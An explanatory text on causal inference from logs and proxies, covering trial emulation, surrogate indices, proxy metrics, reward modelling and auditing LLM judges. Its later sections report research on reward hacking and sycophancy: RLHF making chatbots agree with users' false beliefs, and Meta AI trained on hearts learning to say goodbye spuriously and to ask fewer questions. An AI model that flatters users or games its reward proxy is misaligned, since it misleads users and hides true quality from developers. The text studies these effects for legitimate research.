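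People who switch a feature off may be the ones who enjoy Twitter more without it, or they may be heavy users who like to adjust their settings. Milli and colleagues argue that adjusting for this choice is hard because it requires a good model of what each user wants, and platforms offer such choices partly because they lack one. Better records might still help. The study's 12 characteristics were mostly general facts about an account, such as its age and number of followers, and none measured how much someone had been using Twitter just before switching a feature off.

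### Medicine

Estimates from medical records have matched experiments more closely. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, published by Shirley Wang and colleagues in 2023, researchers used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. They specified each trial, including who could enter and what counted as an outcome, then looked for matching patients in the claims. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' results was 0.82. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, they had picked trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules could be measured in claims data, so these were favourable cases.

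Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired results was 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their correction of July 2026 removed one pair and changed the figures slightly. Two imprecise results can differ a lot and still pass that test, so the 79% does not show that the pairs agreed closely.

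In the 62 pairs where the imitation was close, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% passed, compared with 68% of the other 44. An imitation counted as close only if it had a suitable comparison treatment and an outcome that the records captured well. Trials were excluded from this group if they started treatment in hospital, which claims data don't show, or took patients off their existing drugs, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different actions, not from confounding. The tutoring service would have the same problem if it imitated a trial of compulsory exercises using a log of voluntary ones.

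In 71 per cent of the pairs, the observational study compared the drug with the same alternative as the trial or a similar one. Doctors choosing between two similar drugs for the same illness also have less reason to give one of them to healthier patients. But people who join a training programme or switch off a feature can differ from everybody else in ways that directly affect the outcome.

Observational estimates can agree well with trial estimates on average and still mislead someone who has to make one decision. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which draws on 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial estimates, close to the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. But in 17.6% of comparisons, the two estimates differed significantly and had effects in opposite directions.

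### The surrogate index against long trials

Economists tested the surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from early measures, on nine long-running trials in development economics. They computed the index from each trial's early results and compared it with the long-term effects the trial found. The index underestimated long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. Its standard errors were about half the size of those from the full trials.

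The bias probably arose because the early measures missed part of what the programmes did and the prediction models were imperfect. It showed no relation to how accurately a model predicted the late outcome in observational data, so a team can't use good predictions in its log as evidence that the index will be accurate.

The index was too low on average in these trials, but treating it as a lower limit elsewhere would be risky, because the direction of the error depends on which assumption fails. When a hidden cause raises both the early measure and the late outcome, the index tends to be too high, as it was for the tutoring service's reminders in worlds B and C.

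### Noise that looks like a causal link

An organisation that has run many experiments and recorded both the proxy and the target in each can check more directly whether the actions that raised the proxy also raised the target. Plotting the estimated effects on the target against those on the proxy is the obvious method, but it can show a strong relationship even if no action had any effect.

Suppose the tutoring service runs hundreds of experiments on changes that do nothing, such as new button colours, with 1,000 students in each group. By luck, one group will often contain a few more motivated students than the other. More of its students will then complete the exercises, and more will pass. In the original log, 39% of students both completed and passed, so the covariance between completing and passing is 0.39 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The variance of completion is 0.25. A line through the estimated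 effects will have a slope of about

0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

which is the raw 36-point gap again. More experiments of the same size would only make this figure more precise.

In general, when the same people supply both estimates,

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Now suppose that the changes do affect completion, and that the true effects vary across experiments with variance V while the sampling errors have variance N. If one unit of completion changes passing by β, the slope is about

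(βV + 0.36N) / (V + N)

In world C, where the exercises do harm, β is −0.105 for changes that affect motivated and unmotivated students equally. If V and N are equal, the slope is +0.13, and the service will conclude that completion helps. With ten times as many students in each experiment, N would be a tenth as large and the slope would be −0.06, which has the right sign but understates the harm.

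Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, remove the shared noise by splitting each experiment's participants at random. In the simplest version there are two halves. Let m₁ and m₂ be an experiment's estimated effects on the proxy in each half, and g₂ its estimated effect on the target in the second half. Adding up over all experiments,

estimate of β = Σ m₁g₂ / Σ m₁m₂

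An excess of motivated students in the first half doesn't affect who passes in the second, so the errors in m₁ and g₂ are independent and their product averages βV. The denominator also uses both halves, because noise would inflate m₁ squared and pull the estimate towards zero. In world C, the ratio converges to −0.105 as the number of experiments grows, even if each one is small. Bibaut and colleagues prove that this works when the typical experiment barely moves the proxy, provided there are enough experiments to make up for it.

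### Past experiments as instruments

The split-sample estimate treats each past experiment as an instrument, like the server outages, so a hidden cause of both the proxy and the target no longer biases the comparison. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. A surrogate index fitted to ordinary records would overestimate how much extra viewing reduces cancellations. An archive of experiments can correct this, because the experiments changed viewing without changing people's free time.

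Two-stage least squares, the standard way to combine instruments, amounts here to fitting a line through the average proxy and the average target in each experimental group. Noise in these averages biases the fit, and Alexander Peysakhovich and Dean Eckles showed in 2018 that the bias remains however many experiments of limited size one adds. Splitting the sample removes this bias.

The method still assumes that past actions affected the target only through the recorded short-term measures. Bibaut and colleagues can relax this assumption if other short-term measures are sufficiently rich traces of the missing path, much as maths club membership was a trace of motivation. They also assume, roughly, that the proxy's effect on the target does not vary with the hidden cause in a way that matters for the actions in question. World C violates this assumption. If past reminders, like the server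 outages, changed the behaviour of only unmotivated students, the archive would yield the effect for those students, −18 points, and the service would be badly wrong about the effect of a prize that appealed to motivated ones.

The relationship may also be curved. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) look for any function h of the short-term measures S that satisfies

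E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

where Y is the long-term outcome and A is the experimental group. The average of h must match the average outcome in every group. With K groups this gives only K equations, and many different curves can satisfy all of them. The archive can still determine a new action's effect if all of those curves agree about it. If they don't, larger groups would not settle the matter, and the service would need different experiments.

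### Choosing a proxy from an archive

Many companies use their archives to choose a proxy, not to estimate its causal effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, work with 307 experiments on a large recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the target:

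quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + N/V)

N is the noise in the proxy's estimated effect, and V is how much its true effect varies between experiments. A proxy can therefore fail because it moves differently from the target or because its estimated effect is too noisy.

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose the true effects on a first proxy have a correlation of 0.9 with those on the target, and its noise ratio N/V is 8. A second proxy has a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.25. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.40, so the second is better. With ten times as many users, the ratios fall to 0.8 and 0.125 and the qualities rise to 0.67 and 0.57, so the first is better.

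The trade-off between a proxy's sensitivity and its correlation with the target seems to be common. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments at Google. The measures that most often showed a significant effect tended to have weaker correlations with the long-term target. They combined measures into proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the target and consistently moved in the same direction. They acknowledge that noise in the target makes it hard to separate correlated effects from correlated errors.

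If the target is measurable but noisy, a company can use both the proxy and the target. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives a formula for how much weight to give each when deciding whether to launch a change. With the numbers from one of Chou's simulations, the proxy gets 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and 21% when each has 10,000. The proxy's weight approaches zero as the experiment grows infinitely large.

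*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) finds that removing shared noise before ranking proxies can make the ranking worse. The paper uses an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Real effects accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the estimated effects on the archive's main metric. In a simulation built to resemble this archive, the uncorrected method put two candidates in the right order 82% of the time. Two methods that removed all the shared noise did so 73% and 64% of the time, even though the simulation gave them the exact size of that noise. A milder method that corrected only for noise in the proxy reached 85%.

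Provenzano gives an example with two candidate proxies, A and B. Across experiments, the true effects on A have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the target, and those on B have a covariance of 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise recovers the true values but shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. Ranking them correctly as often as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

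This does not contradict Bibaut and colleagues, whose correction is meant to estimate the size of an effect. In world C, leaving the shared noise in would give the wrong sign. A ranking also can't show whether the best candidate is good enough to optimize.

The result depends on the shared noise being larger for better proxies, which it was in this archive. To check, Provenzano estimated each candidate's effects on one half of the customers and the main metric's effects on the other half, so that shared noise could not make them agree. The candidates' ranking by this agreement had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by shared noise. The shared noise mostly reflects how two measures correlate across customers, which an ordinary log also records. So in this company's data, the proxies that looked best in a log also tended to move with the target when the company changed something.

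This result is encouraging for people who have only a log, but it comes from one archive. A few experiments dominate that archive so heavily that, for the typical candidate, it is equivalent to only about ten experiments. Clickbait would produce the opposite pattern, as the messages did in Lee, Dash and colleagues' simulation.

Provenzano also tested the rankings on experiments not used to produce them. The methods ranked in nearly the order the simulation predicted, although no single difference was statistically significant. When Provenzano tested each proxy's decisions on the same customers who had supplied the proxy readings, the uncorrected method's apparent benefit rose from 0.249 to 0.562, so a company that evaluates its proxy this way will greatly overestimate the proxy's benefit.

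### Actions unlike those already tried

All these methods require the new action to resemble the old ones in some respect. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects of past and future experiments come from the same distribution. They call this a strong assumption, but found no significant evidence against it in their archive of experiments, most of which presumably tested small adjustments to one product.

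Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, try to relax the assumption that all past experiments are comparable. They use 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days. Their method fits the prediction only to past experiments with similar early effects. It also drops the surrogacy assumption, which the DoorDash data contradicted. But two actions can have similar effects for 20 days and then diverge. For example, a discount and a better search page might both raise orders at first, but the discount stops when its budget runs out.

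The tutoring service can partly check for this by leaving out one type of action at a time. If its archive includes reminders, prizes and phone calls, it can predict the results of the phone calls from the other two and compare the prediction with what happened. A large error would show that the link between completion and passing depends on how the service raises completion. A small error would support using the archive to predict the results of other ways of encouraging students to do the same exercises. It would provide little evidence about the effect of halving the exercises, because every experiment in the archive used full-length ones.

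## Reward models fitted to past preferences

Suppose the tutoring service adds a chatbot that answers students' questions. Exam results come too late to judge individual replies, so the service shows students two replies to the same question and records which one they prefer. It fits a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. AI developers use much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to adapt language models to human preferences.

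The score is now the proxy. At best, the log can show which replies students prefer. If the target is exam passes, the service needs separate evidence that students learn more from the replies they prefer.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

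P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points wins 88%. To fit the model, developers adjust r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimizing

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. If thousands of students had compared the same two replies and 75% had chosen the first, its lead would simply be ln 3, or about 1.1 points. But most pairs in a real log occur only once. The reward model therefore has to predict choices from features of the text.

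A reward model can predict past choices using features that are merely correlated with what people prefer. Suppose students using a chatbot service prefer careful replies, and careful replies tend to be long. A model that scores replies by length will then predict many of the recorded choices correctly. But once the service trains its chatbot to raise the score, the chatbot may produce longer replies that are no more careful. The service needs to know what students would choose if only a reply's length changed, but the log contains only their choices among replies that an earlier chatbot happened to write.

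### What recorded comparisons identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the texts a person sees as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if the person would choose y over y′ when shown both with prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Three conditions together are sufficient to identify its average:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned those texts.
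- **Unconfoundedness:** the texts a person sees are independent of what that person would choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring.

Under these conditions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X=x, Y=y, Y′=y′]

so the share of people who chose y in the log is also the share who would choose it if everybody saw those texts. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the difference between the two rewards. It does not give their levels, because adding five points to every response to a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged. The service could learn that students prefer one explanation of fractions to another, but not whether either explanation is any good.

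Positivity cannot be achieved for whole texts, because any log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two conditions on features. *Latent sufficiency* means that a set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about the texts that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has a nonzero probability of occurring. If both conditions hold, one can predict the choice between two new replies from past choices between replies with the same features.

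Some of the features have to describe the prompt, because people want different things from different tasks. For example, they want a summary to be more concise than a story. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant features, so in practice the reward model has to learn them from the text. It may then rely on length or formatting instead of the relevant features, and leaving out a relevant feature also biases the result.

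### Features that rarely come apart

To test how much correlated features matter, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the rating for truthfulness plus three-quarters of the rating for following instructions, and used it to label the better response in each pair. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities. The reward models received the texts and the labels but not the ratings.

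The researchers tested each model on new pairs like those in its training set, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points, so a developer who tested the model only on data like its training data would hardly notice a problem. Accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by almost seven points, towards the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a developer using all of UltraFeedback might expect results close to the third row.

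The reason is that only conflicting pairs help the model work out how much each quality counts. If one response is better on both, it wins whatever the weights are. For normally distributed ratings with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. A larger log would contain more of these pairs, so this is a problem of estimation. It would become a problem of identification only if the two qualities always moved together. The experiment used a formula in place of human judges and fitted small networks to the output of a fixed language model, so the drop could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

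### Users who write their own prompts

Many developers collect comparisons from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. These people both write the prompts and judge the replies, which can violate unconfoundedness. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about more specialized topics than other users and also like technical replies more.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts, who prefer the more technical of two replies 80% of the time, and half are lay users, who prefer it 20% of the time. If experts write 90% of the questions about rare diseases, users will choose the technical reply in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the logged comparisons for those questions. If both groups asked these questions equally often, the figure would be 50%.

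The 74% is still correct for rare diseases as long as the same mix of people keeps asking about them. For a given question, the replies a user sees don't depend on who is asking, much as the tutoring software's random hints didn't depend on motivation. The figure becomes wrong if more lay users start asking about rare diseases. Because a reward model is trained on all the prompts together, it can also score replies to other questions according to the experts' preferences.

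Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied an extreme case using HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Some labellers judged the helpfulness of replies to ordinary requests, while others judged the harmlessness of replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The labeller's objective therefore always matched the type of prompt. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of replies to harmful prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore build training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which objective and prompt type matched in 50% of cases, as if at random, up to 100%.

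They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's objective. The basic one processed the text and the objective together. The second built a representation of the text first and then used a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from this representation. Training rewarded the main network for making that guess fail while still predicting preferences, so that it would discard information about the type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases:

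| Matching cases in training | Basic | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training case matched, all three models scored 64% to 68% on matching cases but below 55% on mismatched ones, where the adversarial model did worst. When 80% of training cases matched, the adversarial model beat the basic model by 4.6 points and the model with separate outputs by 2.7. It made better use of the mismatched training examples than the other two models did, but it still needed them.

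A developer could create such examples by asking some people to judge replies to prompts they would not have written. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random where possible. They also suggest asking people why they chose a reply, because all three models needed the labeller's objective and real logs usually don't record it.

### Biased users who look unbiased

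Random assignment of prompts doesn't help if people's choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI system could detect this from the choices alone. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, such as different ways of revising, and learns from whether each attempt succeeds. At each step the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a rule called Thompson sampling. The AI system sees the picks but not the results.

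A user with a *static bias* misperceives results in a fixed way. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore appears to succeed at a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. An option that works 20% of the time then appears to work 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 27% of the time, and one that works 50% of the time appears to work 45% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's picks have the same distribution as those of an unbiased user whose options actually work 27% and 45% of the time.

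The proof follows the two users step by step. They start with the same beliefs, so both have the same chance of picking any given option. If they pick the same option, they also have the same chance of seeing what looks like a success, so their beliefs change in the same way with the same probability. The same argument applies to every later pick. A test based only on the picks must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of the two users. In simulations, standard classifiers and the statistically optimal rule were both right about 50% of the time.

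When u is larger than v, better options still look better to the user. An AI system that offers whatever the user picks most will tend to offer the best option, although it will underestimate that option's advantage, at 18 points instead of 30 in this example. When u is smaller than v, worse options look better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, values that Biechy and colleagues also simulated, options that work 20% and 50% of the time appear to work 70% and 55% of the time. The user comes to favour the worse option, and the log looks like that of an unbiased user who has found the better one.

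An AI system can learn more by intervening. Suppose it makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option. A user with strong confirmation bias, who increasingly perceives failures as successes as their confidence grows, will keep choosing it. In one simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to tell these two users apart with 95% accuracy. If the system could not make the user pick the option and had to wait for it to come up, it needed 27 rounds. The results for the different biases are:

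| | Watching picks only | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Static bias, v = 0 | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Static bias, v above 0 | Cannot detect it | Can provide evidence, but how much is open |
| Confirmation bias | Open | Detects it if the user is confident enough at the start |

Forcing failures does not expose a static bias with v = 0 because a user with this bias perceives every failure correctly, as an unbiased user does. The bias affects only how the user perceives successes.

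Biechy and colleagues did not test any of this on people, whose biases may be weaker or change over time. They also note that 16 failures in a row would drive many users away, and argue that nobody should fabricate results outside tests that participants have consented to. A more acceptable intervention for the tutoring service would be to give students a practice test on material they studied in different ways and show them the marks.

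### How optimization amplifies sycophancy

Many labellers are biased towards replies that agree with the user. A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common.

RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution reweights the original model's responses:

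new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

with both terms calculated over the original model's responses. If β is small, agreement becomes more common whenever agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score one point higher. The rate rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2.

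The average reward can be misleading under stronger optimization. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, so weak optimization reduces agreement, from 20% to 17% at β = 0.5. But at β = 2, the responses that score 3 become common enough to raise agreement to 58%. A developer who tried only weak optimization would conclude that training on this reward model reduces sycophancy.

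Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to the labellers. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the difference equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when labellers usually prefer the agreeing response. For example, if 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild ones in the other nine.

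To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

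They then applied best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. Comparing average scores had therefore predicted whether optimization would make the chatbot more or less sycophantic. But the comparison relied on questions with known answers and on newly written responses of both kinds, which a log of preferences doesn't usually contain.

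The same theory suggests subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with rare high scores, a penalty of 0.86 points at β = 2 would bring the rate of agreement back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They did not test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may produce responses that the detector misjudges. It also only restores the original model's rate of sycophancy.

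Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people judge replies to their own prompts, because a labeller who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. If so, having someone other than the asker judge the replies would reduce sycophancy as well as the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, but it is a reason to be cautious about reward models trained on live user reactions.

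### Rewriting responses to change one feature

If a log contains too few conflicting pairs, a developer can create more. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with a method called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on these new ones, in which the better version is marked as preferred.

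Such rewrites rarely change only one feature. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. To counter this, Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the clearer one is no better, and the reward model learns not to favour the longer one for its length alone. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which irrelevant features might skew the rewards.

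Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. With the Bradley–Terry formula and Gemma-2-9B as the underlying language model, the results were:

| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
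| All categories | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, and it did worse on difficult chat questions. Another version of Crome, which compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, was more robust than its rivals on 21 of 23 tests that reworded answers or added irrelevant text.

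The advantage also persisted under optimization. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses, a GPT-4 judge rated Crome's pick better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%, with ties in the rest. This test is more relevant than accuracy on fixed pairs because picking from 32 responses gives a reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the result. Picking from 32 responses is still mild optimization compared with training a chatbot against the score.

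A theorem in the paper shows that, in the ideal case where the rewrites are perfect counterfactuals, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The theorem also assumes that changing a relevant feature never changes an irrelevant one, which is false when making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

Crome intervenes on the text but assumes the result, without having a person choose between the original and the rewritten answer. If the language model listed friendliness as a mark of quality, the tutoring service's reward model would learn to favour friendly explanations, whether or not students learned more from them. The service could check this by showing students some of the rewritten pairs and testing what they had learned.

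### Acting on a range of possible rewards

Sometimes the available comparisons fit many different reward functions and nobody can collect more. Many methods then pick one of these functions and proceed as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the decision d whose worst possible loss is smallest:

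minimize over d: max over r in the feasible set of loss(r, d)

This follows the same reasoning as the earlier bounds on the effect of completing exercises. The size of the worst possible loss also shows whether the feedback is informative enough for the decision.

In one example, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and a learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. The learner's feedback is one demonstration and five comparisons. The reward functions that fit this feedback give estimates from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

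Taking the midpoint halves the worst-case error, but the range here includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which way of steering Alice prefers. The method makes this uncertainty visible, whereas a single fitted reward function would have produced a definite answer.

Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm that efficiently finds the two ends of the range for problems of this kind and accounts for limited data. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, but biased feedback can make this assumption false. If the tutoring service inferred rewards from the choices of a student who mistakes failures for successes and vice versa, the feasible set might exclude the true reward, and the actual result could be worse than the computed worst case.

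### Auditing a cheap judge

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, because expert judgements are expensive. These automatic judges tend to favour long and elaborate answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, correct the judge with a small set of trusted labels, in four steps:

1. Collect trusted labels for a small share of the responses from an existing system.
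2. Fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected trusted label. The curve may also take account of the response's length, but it may not fall as the score rises.
3. Generate new responses from each system under consideration, have the judge score them, and average the converted scores.
4. Collect a few trusted labels for each new system and check that the average error is zero.

The first three steps apply the surrogate index, with the judge's score as the surrogate. The fourth step checks whether the relationship between score and label holds, on average, for each new system.

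Suppose the tutoring service finds that replies with a high judge score have an average trusted rating of 0.8, and the others average 0.4. A new chatbot gets a high score on 70% of its replies, so the forecast is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If experts then rate a sample of its replies at 0.50 on average, the curve doesn't hold for the new chatbot. The service would have to refit the curve with labels on the new chatbot's replies or stop reporting a value for it.

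Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They evaluated five systems, including one instructed to be unhelpful. With trusted labels for 5% of the responses, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost. Its average accuracy across all the settings they tried was 94%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on raw judge scores missed it in all 50 runs. The unhelpful system failed the audit because its trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the forecast.

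Inverse propensity scoring, which evaluated the systems from old responses alone, ranked pairs correctly only 38% of the time in its standard self-normalized form and 47% of the time with stabilized weights, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A response is a long sequence of words, and a different system rarely produces the same sequence. For systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell within the range that covers 90% of the new system's output. Stabilizing the weights kept a few responses from dominating the estimate but could not make up for responses missing from the logs.

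The trusted labels in this test came from GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap language model can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either agrees with people. The audit also checks only the judge's average error. If the judge overrates a chatbot's explanations of algebra and underrates its explanations of geometry by the same amount, the errors cancel and the chatbot passes the audit.

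Small audits also miss small shifts in the average error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, an audit with 100 labels has a standard error of 0.025, so it would almost certainly detect a shift of 0.31 but would usually miss one of 0.03. A developer who trains a chatbot to raise the converted score should repeat the audit as training proceeds, because each round produces a system that the earlier labels don't cover.

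## Deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

Instead of asking people to compare replies, a company that runs a chatbot can record how users react in ordinary use, for instance whether they press a heart or come back the next day, and train the chatbot to produce more of those reactions. Companies usually check the result with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. As with the tutoring software's random hints, randomisation prevents confounding, but the test measures effects only on the outcomes the company records.

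### Hearts at Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's assistant, can react to a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the assistant to earn more hearts, as a proxy for satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because of a regression on usage records. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

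The regression adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but not for how much they already liked it. People who already like the assistant probably leave more hearts and return more often, regardless of what it writes.

Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that the model could predict hearts for versions that nobody had trained to raise its score, but it is not evidence about retention.

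They next trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts:

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts per reply | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
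| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts, from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, is too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Han and colleagues calculated its p-value, 0.034, as if every prompt were independent, but they had randomised by user, and each user may send many prompts.

Helpfulness reportedly fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score comes from a reward model fitted to annotators' choices and has an arbitrary zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

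Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In the logged conversations, the end of the conversation led to both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model learned the association, and training on its score made the assistant say goodbye more often, even when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

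Goodbyes alone can't explain the 28% increase in hearts. Even if the word "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of replies would raise hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

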